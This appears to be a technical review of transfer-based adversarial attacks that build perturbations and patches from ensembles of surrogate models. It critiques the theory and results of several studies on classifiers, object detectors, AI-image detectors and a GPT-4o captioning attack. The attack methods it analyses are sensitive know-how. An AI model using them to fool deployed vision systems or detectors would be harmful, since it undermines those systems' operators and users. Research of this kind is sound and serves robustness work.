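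With six surrogates and the degrees of freedom they use, "sufficiently" at the usual 5% level means a ratio of about 5. The test would be far more sensitive if the noise were independent in every pixel, but the peaks of image classifiers are unlikely to vary that way. The assumption about the plain average holds only when all surrogates are equally curved. In the example with curvatures of 9 and 1, the ensemble's optimum was 0.1, while the plain average of the peaks is 0.5.

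A more serious problem is that the test compares two candidates chosen in advance, while an attack searches many points for one where the surrogates' peaks lie close together. The search will tend to find points where the peaks are close only because of quirks of those particular surrogates. The spread around the chosen point will therefore usually be smaller for the surrogates than for the population.

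The theorem also requires the surrogates to be independent draws, and related models can have neighbouring peaks for reasons that don't extend to the target. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of a defence for speech recognition, is an extreme case because its surrogates were six checkpoints from a single training process. Against the defended system, the combined attack of Chen and colleagues raised the word error rate by only two to three percentage points more than an attack on a single surrogate, and it required about 12 times as much gradient computation. The defence was built to prevent transfer, so the surrogates' similarity may not fully explain the small gain.

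### Replacing distance with gradient products

Finding each surrogate's nearest peak at every step would be expensive. Chen and colleagues replace the distances with something cheaper, the dot products between the surrogates' gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of model i's loss at x. In the quadratic approximation, the gradient grows in proportion to curvature and distance, so

$$g_i = -H_i(x-p_i), \qquad \|x-p_i\|_2^2 = \|H_i^{-1} g_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; M\,\|g_i\|_2^2$$

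where M is the largest value of ‖Hᵢ⁻¹‖² among the surrogates. Summing over n surrogates and expanding the square of the summed gradients gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|x-p_i\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\Big[\Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|_2^2 - 2\sum_{j<i} g_i \cdot g_j\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues argue that the gradients sum to zero at the ensemble's optimum, which makes the first term in the brackets disappear. The bound is then proportional to minus the sum of the dot products, so raising those products lowers the bound.

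The argument fails when the solution lies on the edge of the budget, where the attacker may have stopped while every surrogate's loss was still rising. Suppose the budget limits x to at most 1, and two surrogates of curvature 1 have peaks at 3 and 5. The attacker stops at x = 1, where the gradients are 2 and 4. The mean squared distance from x to the peaks is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The full expression also gives (36 − 16)/2 = 10, but omitting the squared sum of the gradients, 36, gives −8, which is impossible because an average of squared distances cannot be negative.

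Real attacks probably don't reach a point where the gradients cancel. Six gradients of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −0.2 with one another, or 0 if the average includes each gradient's cosine with itself. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 0.185 between surrogates for the momentum attack and 0.193 for their own attack. Gradients of very unequal length could cancel even with a positive average, but these values suggest that the attacks stopped while several surrogates still shared a direction of ascent.

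The constant M causes a different problem. It contains the inverse of the curvature, so it grows as the landscape becomes flatter, and it is infinite if the loss is perfectly flat in any direction. A simple case shows the consequences. Two surrogates have the losses

$$\ell_1(x) = -\tfrac{a}{2}(x-1)^2, \qquad \ell_2(x) = -\tfrac{a}{2}(x+1)^2$$

Their peaks are at +1 and −1, and their average is highest at x = 0. The gradients there are a and −a, so they sum to zero and their product is −a². The table compares three versions of this case, all evaluated at x = 0.

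| Curvature a | Peaks | Gradient product | Cosine | Mean squared distance | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | ±1 | −0.01 | −1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | ±0.1 | −0.01 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Cutting the curvature from 1 to 0.1 moves the gradient product from −1 to −0.01 without moving either peak. M rises from 1 to 100, so the bound stays at 1. Moving the peaks to ±0.1 instead changes the product by the same amount, so an attacker who sees only the product can't tell whether the peaks are closer or the landscape is flatter. Either change helps because it reduces the shortfall.

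Dot products grow without limit as gradients get longer, so Chen and colleagues use the cosine in practice. In this example the cosine is even less informative, because two gradients that sum to zero point in opposite directions, which makes their cosine −1 however near the peaks are. With more surrogates, or away from the optimum, the cosine can vary and may be a useful guide, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

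### What the two components change

The attack has a component for each property. The flatness component adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training networks. It estimates how far the ensemble's loss could fall within a short distance of x and favours points where that fall is small. It uses the surrogates' averaged logits, whereas the bound contains the curvature of each model at its own peak. The average can look flat even where the individual models' losses are not. In the first row of the table, for example, the average loss has zero slope at 0, while one surrogate's loss is rising and the other's is falling.

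The gradient-agreement component favours points where the surrogates' gradients have higher cosine similarity. It also rescales each surrogate's gradient to the same length so that models with long gradients don't dominate the attack. This rescaling is not part of the common-weakness idea, but it could affect the results considerably.

Chen and colleagues derive the agreement component with an approximation that drops one term, which they justify with a heat map in which the full matrix looks almost like the identity. This is weak evidence, because in 150,000 dimensions the matrix would look like that for nearly any gradient. A better justification is that the size of the dropped term depends on the cosine between two surrogates' gradients, and these cosines are small. The derivation also requires very small internal steps, but in the experiments a single internal step, before the attack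 cut it back to the budget, was long enough to change a typical pixel value by about twice the whole budget. The component may work well, but at that step size the derivation gives little reason to expect it to.

### The classifier experiments

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a perturbation budget of 16 in the maximum norm and six surrogates. Four surrogates were ordinary residual networks. The other two, a ResNet-50 and the small transformer XCiT-S12, were adversarially trained. The 31 targets were 16 ordinary networks, eight adversarially trained ones and seven with other defences. The baseline attacks averaged the surrogates' logits, which Dong and colleagues had found to be the strongest simple way to combine classifiers.

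One set of runs left out momentum, which makes each component's effect easier to see. The table shows untargeted attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the targets in each group.

| Targets | Plain iterative attack | Flatness | Gradient agreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks | 69.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 85.2 |
| 8 adversarially trained networks | 29.8 | 36.5 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
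| 7 other defences | 88.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 83.5 |
| All 31 | 63.7 | 73.4 | 85.8 | 82.5 |

The flatness component raised success on 30 of the 31 targets, usually by a moderate amount. Momentum alone did almost as well, with an average of 71.6%. The gradient-agreement component had a much larger effect on adversarially trained networks, where it more than doubled the success rate. The high rates against the other defences are weaker evidence about unseen models, since six of those seven defences protect a ResNet-50, an architecture also used as a surrogate.

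If curvature and distance were separate factors, combining the two components should work better than using either alone. Without momentum, the combination did worse on average than gradient agreement alone. Chen and colleagues report a further gain from the combination at this budget when momentum was used, but at a budget of 4, also with momentum, it did worse than gradient agreement alone on all 16 ordinary networks. The components may interfere with each other, or their effects may partly overlap, as those of flatness and the gradient product did in the one-dimensional example.

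Chen and colleagues also looked directly for flatness and closeness. Starting from a finished adversarial example, they continued the attack on each target separately to find a nearby peak, and plotted the loss along the line towards it. As the account predicts, the curves were flatter and the peaks closer with the combined attack than with the momentum attack. However, the two attacks differ in several ways at once, and the plots show only one line per model. Later studies, including *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), examine flatness more closely.

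The average cosine between the surrogates' gradients rose by only 0.008. Between surrogates and targets it rose by a third, from 0.024 to 0.032, but stayed within the range that Liu and colleagues found on clean images. The rise among the surrogates seems too small to account by itself for a doubling of success on adversarially trained networks.

### When a surrogate resembles the target

Chen and colleagues observe that gradient agreement helps most when at least one surrogate resembles the target. Against ViT-B/16, a transformer, it raised the momentum attack's success rate by nearly 30 percentage points, with one transformer among the six surrogates. They argue that plain averaging lets the other surrogates outweigh the one relevant surrogate, while their method makes use of it.

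They also ran the attack with only the four ordinary residual networks as surrogates, which is a good test of this claim. All the attacks in the table below use momentum.

| Target | Momentum alone | With flatness | With gradient agreement | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 52.9 | 61.9 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 60.3 | 70.8 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| MaxViT-T (transformer) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 56.7 | 54.5 |
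| 8 adversarially trained networks (average) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 36.8 | 36.7 |

Without the two adversarially trained surrogates, the advantage of gradient agreement on adversarially trained targets shrinks to two points. On the three transformers, gradient agreement reduces transfer, while flatness still adds 9 to 11 points.

The same runs support the claim that averaging can make poor use of a relevant surrogate. Adding the two adversarially trained surrogates raised the plain momentum attack's average success on adversarially trained targets only from 34.8% to 37.2%.

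*RAID* (2025), a benchmark of systems that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones, provides independent evidence. Its ensemble attacks used six of seven detectors as surrogates and the remaining one as the target. The benchmark measured how much each attack reduced the target's AUROC, which reflects how well a detector ranks generated images against real ones. At a budget of 8, examples built on one convolutional detector reduced the AUROC of a closely related detector by 99.1%. Averaging the losses of that detector and five others produced a reduction of only 53.8%, while the combined attack of Chen and colleagues produced one of 93.7%. For the one detector without a close relative in the set, the combined attack increased the reduction only slightly over averaging, from 48.3% to 51.7%.

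These results fit the explanation based on resemblance, but they don't show that the attack found a point near every model's peak. Adversarially trained networks tend to have smoother losses with shorter gradients, so they may contribute little to a plain average compared with ordinary networks. Rescaling every gradient to the same length would restore their influence even if it didn't bring the peaks closer together. A plain average of rescaled gradients would be a useful control because it would keep the equal weighting without encouraging agreement.

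The advantage in *RAID* also depended on the budget. Across all seven detectors, the combined attack averaged 85.7% success at a budget of 8, compared with 70.6% for averaged losses. At 16 the figures were 89.6% and 81.7%, and at 32 they were nearly equal, at 89.5% and 88.7%. On one detector, the combined attack's success fell from 90.6% to 70.9% as the budget rose from 8 to 32. Every perturbation allowed at 8 is also allowed at 32, so the attack must have moved past points that worked well on this detector to points that worked better on the surrogates.

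The same paper cites a larger comparison by Brau and colleagues, which covered 13 ensemble attacks and 17 combinations of surrogates and targets. They found that simply averaging losses worked as well as or better than more elaborate methods, including the combined attack. Results could easily vary this much between benchmarks if a method's benefit depends on having a surrogate similar to the target.

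### Equal computation

The combined attack evaluates each surrogate's gradient twice per iteration, so it uses twice the computation of the momentum attack for the same number of iterations. Chen and colleagues therefore plotted average success on the 31 targets against the number of iterations. With five iterations, their attack used about as much computation as the momentum attack with ten, and it still succeeded more often than the other methods. The gradient-agreement component needs no more gradient evaluations than momentum alone, so extra computation can't explain its gains. In *RAID*, tripling the number of iterations changed the success of the loss-averaging attack by at most 4.6 points, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap at a budget of 8 either.

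The advantage over attacks that need more computation is less consistent. SSA, which computes gradients on many copies of the image with altered frequencies, needs about ten times as many gradient evaluations as the combined attack. Chen and colleagues found that, with only the four residual surrogates, adding their method to SSA lowered its success on all three transformers in the table above, for example from 81.4% to 71.7% on ViT-B/16. It also lowered SSA's success on seven of the eight adversarially trained networks.

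### The object-detector experiment

Object detectors mark where things are in an image. Chen and colleagues trained a single adversarial patch, a small picture to paste onto people in many photographs, to stop detectors from finding those people. The surrogates were YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, two versions of a widely used detector family. The patch succeeds when mean average precision, a standard score of detection quality, is low on photographs not used to train it.

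| Detectors tested | Patch trained on YOLOv5 alone | Plain loss averaging | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (surrogate in both ensembles) | 34.17 | 8.08 | 2.32 |
| YOLOv5 (surrogate for all three patches) | 7.98 | 19.21 | 2.06 |
| Six unseen detectors (average) | 41.1 | 37.4 | 12.4 |
| All eight (average) | 36.10 | 31.48 | 9.85 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the fall from 31.48 to 9.85, but that average includes the two surrogates. On the six unseen detectors, precision still fell from 37.4 to 12.4. Plain averaging gained only about four points over the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone, so nearly all the improvement came with the new method.

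However, precision also fell on the surrogates, which complicates the explanation. The combined attack reduced precision on YOLOv5 to 2.06, compared with 7.98 for a patch trained on YOLOv5 alone. An optimiser that has to fool only one detector should be able to do at least as well on that detector as one that has to fool two, so the single-detector patch probably either stopped short of its best value or overfitted its training photographs. Chen and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, and take the result as evidence that their method improves transfer between photographs as well as between models. Precision on the training photographs would help to distinguish the two, because poor optimisation would raise it and overfitting would not. If the baseline was poorly optimised, part of the gain on unseen detectors may also come from better optimisation rather than from flat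 or neighbouring peaks.

Chen and colleagues suggest that loss averaging did poorly because its patch relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, the more vulnerable detector, and they note that the patch looks like the YOLOv5 one. The precision scores don't support this explanation. The averaged patch reduced YOLOv3's precision to 8.08, compared with 34.17 for the YOLOv5 patch and 12.35 for a patch trained on YOLOv3 alone. Averaging weakened the attack on YOLOv5 instead, where precision rose from 7.98 to 19.21.

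## The view that surrogates are a sample of possible models

The statistical view of transfer starts from the fact that an attack fits the particular surrogates it uses, a problem that Chen and colleagues' F-test leaves out. This view assumes that the surrogates and the target are drawn from the same population of models, described by a probability distribution. The attacker wants an image that fools the whole population but can check it only on the N models at hand.

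Yao, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem using the mathematics that relates a model's training error to its error on new data. In their conference slides (2025), they extend Dong and colleagues' analogy between surrogates and training data. Diverse surrogates correspond to independent data, and lower complexity should help in both settings.

### Population loss and transferability error

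The population loss of an image x is its expected loss over all models:

$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\ell(f(\theta; x), y)\big]$$

The empirical loss, L_E, is the average over the N surrogates, which an ensemble attack tries to maximise.

Let x* be the image within the budget that has the highest population loss, and x̂ the one that has the highest empirical loss. The transferability error is the loss the attacker misses by having only a sample:

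$$TE = L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x})$$

The error can't be negative, and it is zero when no other image within the budget would do better against the population of models. An attack with zero error can still fail. If no allowed perturbation fools any model, the error and the success rate are both zero.

A short proof relates this error to the gap between the two losses. Adding and subtracting the empirical losses gives

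$$TE = \big[L_P(x^*) - L_E(x^*)\big] + \big[L_E(x^*) - L_E(\hat{x})\big] + \big[L_E(\hat{x}) - L_P(\hat{x})\big]$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative because x̂ has the highest empirical loss. Each of the other two brackets is a gap between population and empirical loss at a single image. If no image has a gap larger than Δ, the error is at most 2Δ. For example, suppose Δ is 0.1 and two images have population losses of 0.6 and 0.4, but both have an empirical loss of 0.5. The attacker can't tell them apart and may choose the one with the lower population loss, which gives an error of 0.2.

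The proof assumes the attacker finds the true maximum of the empirical loss. A real attack stops below it, and the shortfall adds to the bound.

### Why a small sample misleads

The number of surrogates affects which candidate an attacker chooses. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate images. One fools any given model with probability 0.9, and the other 999 do so with probability 0.5, all independently. With four surrogates, about 62 of the 999 fool all four by luck. The better candidate fools all four with a probability of about two-thirds, but the attacker can't distinguish it from the lucky ones. Choosing at random among the images that fool all four, the attacker picks the better candidate about 1% of the time.

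With 64 surrogates, the luckiest ordinary candidate typically fools about 45 of them and the good one about 58, so the attacker now almost always picks the good one. The average transferability error, counting 1 for a fooled model and 0 otherwise, falls from about 0.4 to nearly zero.

The number of surrogates an attacker needs also depends on the number of candidate images. With two candidates, four surrogates would usually be enough to favour the better one. An attacker who can search more images needs more surrogates to avoid being misled, and the theorem includes a term for this.

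### An earlier argument for patches

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) made a similar argument about adversarial patches against object detectors. They started from the standard learning theory result that a trained model's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most roughly √(log c / N), where N is the number of training examples and c measures the complexity of the set of models that training can choose from. They then treated the patch as the trained model and pairs of an image and a detector as the training data. More images, more detectors or a simpler patch should then reduce overfitting.

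They wanted to use only one surrogate, so they imitated extra data by altering the training images, randomly perturbing the detector's internal layers and masking parts of the patch during training. A patch trained this way on YOLOv2 reduced mean average precision on seven unseen detectors to 9.2, compared with 36.5 for an earlier method. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, it fell from 57.2 to 40.3.

The argument supports this method only loosely. A thousand images paired with one detector still include only one draw from the population of detectors, and random variants of that detector may all share its quirks. Huang and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule and the patch size in training, so the imitated data may not account for the whole improvement.

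### The complexity term

The theorem of Yao and colleagues covers losses between 0 and β. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of surrogates, and for any α above 1,

$$TE \le 4R_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}$$

The first term accounts for the attacker's freedom to search. R_N is a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available images can match random patterns:

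$$R_N = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{x}\,\big(\sigma_1 \ell_1(x) + \dots + \sigma_N \ell_N(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓᵢ(x) is the loss of surrogate i at image x, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. For every pattern of tosses, one looks for an image with a high loss on the +1 surrogates and a low loss on the −1 surrogates. If such an image exists for every pattern, and losses are 0 or 1, R_N is ½ regardless of the number of surrogates. The first term alone is then 2, which is more than the largest possible error. If no allowed image fools any surrogate, R_N is 0.

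Nakkiran's reversed ensemble attack suggests that R_N may be large for real networks. He could fool one network while using the gradients of ten others to keep those ten correct. If attackers can produce other combinations of fooled and correct networks as easily, R_N for such a group would be near ½.

For fully connected networks, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$R_N \le \frac{\big(\sqrt{2\,l\ln 2} + 1\big)\,B\,T}{\sqrt{N}}$$

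where l is the number of layers, B the greatest length of the input vector, and T the product, over the layers, of the largest weight norm in any surrogate. The limit shrinks as 1/√N, but it starts very high. Take three layers with a norm of 5 each and inputs of length 10. Then T is 125 and the limit is about 3,800/√N, so bringing 4R_N below 1 would take about 231 million surrogates.

### The price of dependence

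The second term allows for an unlucky draw of surrogates. Ordinary results of this kind require independent draws. To do without that assumption, Yao and colleagues use a method by Esposito and Mondelli (2023), in *Concentration without Independence via Information Measures*. It treats the draws as independent and then pays a price for the pretence. If a misleading sample would have probability q under independence, its true probability is at most

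$$q^{1/\gamma}\, H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}$$

The Hellinger integral H compares the surrogates' joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent but had the same individual distributions. It equals 1 for independent surrogates and grows with dependence. Suppose a population contains two equally common kinds of model, and all N surrogates are always the same kind. With α = 2, H is 2 to the power N − 1. Its logarithm grows linearly with N, which offsets the division by N in the second term, so that term never falls below about 3.5. This makes sense because adding models of one kind gives no information about the other.

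Networks trained separately from independent random starting points on one dataset are independent draws from the population of networks that this dataset produces, even if they often agree. Yao and colleagues argue that surrogates can't be independent because networks trained for similar tasks tend to be right on the same easy images and wrong on the same hard ones. But networks can agree without depending on each other, just as two coins that each land heads 90% of the time will agree on 82% of tosses although neither affects the other.

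Independence does fail in other common situations. Surrogates may start from the same pretrained weights or come from one training run. The attacker may also care about a wider population that includes networks trained on other data, and surrogates that were all trained on ImageNet are not independent samples from that population.

This term is smaller when the surrogates are drawn independently. Yao and colleagues conclude from it that surrogates should be diverse, but diversity is a different property from independence. An attacker who chooses each new surrogate to be as unlike the earlier ones as possible makes the draws dependent and therefore raises H.

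The term can also be very large. Yao and colleagues consider a case where each model has t possible parameter settings and H is at most t to the power f. They describe f as the number of key models from which the rest are resampled, but the formula fits a case where f surrogates duplicate others. If f grows more slowly than N, the term approaches zero as N grows. However, a network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power 32 million possible settings, so even one duplicate would keep the term above 1 until N reached about 400 million.

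The written proof has a gap at the step that introduces the coin tosses. That step swaps individual surrogates between two samples, which leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the surrogates are independent. The gap looks repairable, because the penalty in the second term already allows the proof to take its averages over independent draws.

### The bound in numbers

The bound is very loose even under ideal conditions. The table shows only the bound's second term, assuming independent surrogates, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. With these losses the error can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information.

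| Surrogates | α = 2 | Best case, as α grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| 18 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 171 | 0.998 | 0.73 |

With α = 2, the term first drops below 1 at 171 surrogates. For any α, this takes at least 92 surrogates. The complexity term is added to this term.

The bound is loose partly because the proof uses the largest gap over all images twice. Since x* doesn't depend on the surrogates, a bound for one fixed image is enough for x*. For independent surrogates, treating x* separately and using the standard one-sided inequality reduces the first term to 2R_N and the second to about 5.7/√N. The second term then drops below 1 with 33 surrogates, but it is still 2.9 with four.

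Yao and colleagues also derive a bound on the average gap between the two losses. It replaces R_N with the mutual information I between the adversarial example and the surrogates, which measures how much information the finished example contains about the models used to make it. With independent surrogates and losses up to 1, the bound approaches √(I/2N) as α grows. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.1 with four surrogates, the example could contain only about 0.12 bits of information about them, which means the attack would hardly be using them.

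These bounds can still help researchers choose what to test, because they show how the number of surrogates, the dependence between them and the attacker's freedom to fit them could each affect transfer. But they can't explain why four surrogates work better than one, because they are too loose to rule out any error in either case. A smaller bound also doesn't imply a smaller error, because the bound shrinks as 1/√N while the true error could fall faster or could have been small from the start.

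The theorem also assumes that the target comes from the surrogates' population, which Yao and colleagues propose to widen to all sufficiently accurate models.

### Ensembles of up to 64 surrogates

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Chuan Liu and colleagues (2024) measured transfer across a much wider range of ensemble sizes. They collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers, from the early AlexNet to vision transformers, and randomly selected ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The seven targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. The attack combined Chen and colleagues' method with SSA, which alters image frequencies. For each of 100 images, it tried to make the targets predict each of five chosen labels, such as "cat" and "ship", with a maximum-norm budget of 8.

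Targeted success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of N:

$$\text{success rate} = a \log N + C$$

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The values of a and C differed between targets and labels. The mean squared errors of the fits imply a typical miss of 5 or 6 points, about what chance would produce with 100 images. The line must flatten eventually because success can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Chuan Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 to avoid reaching that limit too soon.

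At small N, success varied widely with the choice of surrogates, as the sampling view predicts. But because all the ensembles were drawn from the same pool of 64 models, large ensembles look more stable than they would if each used new models. Two random ensembles of 32 share half their members on average, and only one ensemble of 64 is possible.

Larger ensembles are also more likely to include a model from the target's family. ResNeXt is a type of residual network, and seven of the 64 surrogates are ordinary or wide residual networks. A random ensemble contains at least one of these seven 11% of the time when N is 1, 38% when N is 4 and 88% when N is 16. Some of the rise in success on ResNeXt may therefore come from including a residual network, and averaging over more models may contribute less than the line suggests.

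Chuan Liu and colleagues found similar trends on defended classifiers and on models that describe images in words. They also used 12 versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, as surrogates. With a budget of 16, OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object in its descriptions of 52% to 99% of images, depending on which of five objects was chosen. They report success above 90%, but the average over the five objects is 86%.

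### Loss and success rate

The bound of Yao and colleagues limits a loss, but the logarithmic law describes a success rate, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose two target models assign the true label probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 on one adversarial image. The average cross-entropy loss is 3.5, and the attack fools only the first model. On another image, both models assign the true label a probability of 0.3 and some other label a higher one. The average loss is only 1.2, but the attack fools both models.

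Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so the theorem applies only to a capped version of it. If the loss is instead 1 for a fooled model and 0 otherwise, the population loss is the attack's success rate over the population. But attackers can't use the gradient of this loss, because it only jumps between two values.

Chuan Liu and colleagues derive a rate faster than 1/√N for the gap in loss between the optimum for N surrogates and the optimum for the whole population. They assume that the surrogates are independent and that the first optimum approaches the second as N grows. Near a smooth optimum, a small displacement of the image changes the loss in proportion to the square of the displacement. The displacement shrinks as 1/√N, so the gap in loss shrinks as 1/N. The proof requires the gradient to be zero at the optimum, which is often not the case when an attack uses its full perturbation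 budget.

For cross-entropy, they estimate the excess loss as about D/(2N), where D is the number of pixel values and N is the number of surrogates. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, this gives about 1,176, but the losses they measured were roughly between 0 and 10. The derivation equates the curvature of the loss with the variation among the surrogates' gradients. That identity holds when the labels are drawn at random from a model's own predicted probabilities, but a targeted attack fixes the label. They caution that public ImageNet models don't strictly meet the independence assumption, and that their theorems are only a sign of convergence.

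They also claim that the measured loss on the targets falls "exponentially" with N and that this is much tighter than the earlier bounds of Huang et al. and Yao et al. (In a targeted attack, the loss is measured against the label the attacker chose, so the attacker wants it to fall.) However, they fitted straight lines to the loss against the logarithm of N. On such a line, each doubling of the ensemble lowers the loss by the same amount, which is far slower than an exponential fall. A curve fitted to seven targets is also not a bound, because it gives no guarantee about other models.

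The measurements could still show which rate describes real attacks better. The table gives the percentage of the total fall in loss, from 1 surrogate to 64, that each doubling of the number of surrogates would contribute.

| Doubling | Straight line in log N | Constant plus a multiple of 1/√N | Constant plus a multiple of 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 16.7 | 33.5 | 50.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 16.7 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
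| 4 to 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| 8 to 16 | 16.7 | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| 16 to 32 | 16.7 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| 32 to 64 | 16.7 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

These patterns look very different, but the reported fits may not be enough to tell them apart. If the loss fell by 5 units along the 1/√N curve, the best straight line fitted to it would have a mean squared error of about 0.22. Chuan Liu and colleagues report errors between 0.05 and 0.46, with three of the five labels above 0.22. A 1/N curve with the same total fall would give an error of about 0.65, higher than any they report. The loss data may therefore be compatible with the 1/√N rate for some labels, though this depends on how far the loss fell.

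The choice of attack matters too. With the plain momentum attack, success rose with N but fell short of the logarithmic trend. Chuan Liu and colleagues attribute this to conflict among the surrogates' gradients, which nearly cancel in large ensembles and stall the attack. If so, the attack would be far from the maximum of the empirical loss in the proof above, and extra surrogates couldn't make up for that. But the momentum attack rescales each gradient and uses only the signs of the accumulated direction, so a short average gradient doesn't shorten its steps. A short gradient could also mean that the attack is already close to a maximum. Comparing the final empirical losses of the different attacks would help decide between these explanations.

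### Whether simpler surrogates transfer better

Because the complexity term depends on weight norms, Yao and colleagues advise attackers to use simpler surrogates, though only "in cases of overfitting". In one test of this advice, they capped the norm of each weight vector during training, then measured the classification accuracy of six network types under attack, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

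| Largest norm allowed | Three fully connected types (%) | Three convolutional types (%) | All six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85.95 | 98.16 | 92.05 |
| 0.5 | 67.24 | 97.50 | 82.37 |
| 1 | 58.90 | 96.79 | 77.85 |
| 2 | 61.09 | 96.77 | 78.93 |
| 4 | 61.42 | 96.79 | 79.11 |
| 5 | 62.78 | 98.12 | 80.45 |

The attack was strongest when the norm was capped at 1. Yao and colleagues take the weaker results at lower and higher caps as support for a moderate limit on complexity. But relaxing the cap from 0.1 to 1 strengthened the attack by 14.2 points, while relaxing it from 1 to 5 weakened it by only 2.6. For a three-layer network, the second change lets the product T grow up to 125-fold, so the bound greatly overstates the effect of that change. The attack hardly worked on the convolutional types at any setting.

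A plausible explanation for the poor result at 0.1, which the theorem does not cover, is that networks with such small weights are too restricted to learn the task well. If the target's weights have no such cap, the surrogates no longer come from the target's population, and lower complexity gives a better estimate of the loss over the wrong population.

Yao and colleagues also tested the advice on ImageNet. They fine-tuned three surrogates (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and the transformer Visformer) with a loss that encourages the network to give most classes a probability of exactly zero. Fine-tuning reduced the overall weight norm by 11% for VGG-16, 21% for Visformer and 1% for Inception-v3. The table compares attack success rates (%) before and after fine-tuning for the five target architectures that weren't among the surrogates. SVRE reduces the variance among the surrogates' gradients, and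 SIA applies random transformations to parts of the image.

| Target | Momentum attack | SVRE | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0 → 68.9 | 65.2 → 66.9 | 97.2 → 98.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 76.8 → 79.2 | 79.0 → 81.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 37.3 → 39.0 | 32.4 → 34.2 | 75.9 → 79.2 |
| PiT-B | 53.8 → 54.5 | 49.2 → 51.3 | 91.9 → 93.2 |
| Swin-T | 66.7 → 68.1 | 64.3 → 65.9 | 96.1 → 97.5 |

Success rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average across all 15, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share the same three surrogates. Lower complexity may not have caused the gain. Fine-tuning also gave the surrogates extra training and changed the shape of their outputs, and either could affect the gradients that the attack follows. Fine-tuning the same networks for equally long with the ordinary loss would separate the effect of extra training from that of the new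 loss. Isolating complexity would also require reducing the weight norms without changing the loss.

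## Splitting expected loss into vulnerability and diversity

Besides their upper bound on the transferability error, Yao and colleagues derived an exact formula for the population loss. It splits the loss at an adversarial example into vulnerability, which is the loss of the models' average prediction, and diversity, which is the variance of their predictions around that average. The formula is correct, but it doesn't support their advice that attackers should choose diverse surrogates as well as strong ones.

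### Deriving the formula

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and squared loss. Let f be the output of a randomly drawn model at image x, and let m be the average output over the population. The error of one model is then

$$f - y = (f - m) + (m - y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(f − m)(m − y). The factor m − y is the same for every model, and f − m averages to zero, so the cross term disappears from the average:

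$$L_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \underbrace{(m-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[(f-m)^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

Suppose the true label is +1 and half the models output 0.5 while the other half output −0.5. Their losses are 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25. The mean output is 0, so the vulnerability is 1 and the variance is 0.25, which also sum to 1.25.

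The population loss of the best allowed image is constant, so raising either vulnerability or diversity lowers the transferability error, as long as the other doesn't fall.

Statisticians know this formula as the bias–variance decomposition and usually apply it to a model retrained many times on fresh data. Bias measures how far the average prediction is from the right answer, and variance measures how much the predictions change between training runs. An attacker wants to increase the total, which training is meant to reduce.

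### Cross-entropy and averaged logits

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy rather than squared loss. Yao and colleagues obtain a similar split with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p. When the label gives all its probability to one class, K(y‖f) is the ordinary cross-entropy. (Their printed statement reverses the two arguments, which would make the loss infinite for almost any prediction, but the proof has them in the right order.) For N surrogates with predicted distributions f₁ to f_N,

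$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i K(y\,\|\,f_i) = K(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i K(\bar f\,\|\,f_i)$$

Here f̄ is the geometric mean of the surrogates' probabilities for each class, rather than the ordinary average, rescaled so that the class probabilities add up to one. If two surrogates in a two-class task assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true label, f̄ assigns it 0.5. The average cross-entropy is then 1.20, of which 0.69 is vulnerability and 0.51 is diversity.

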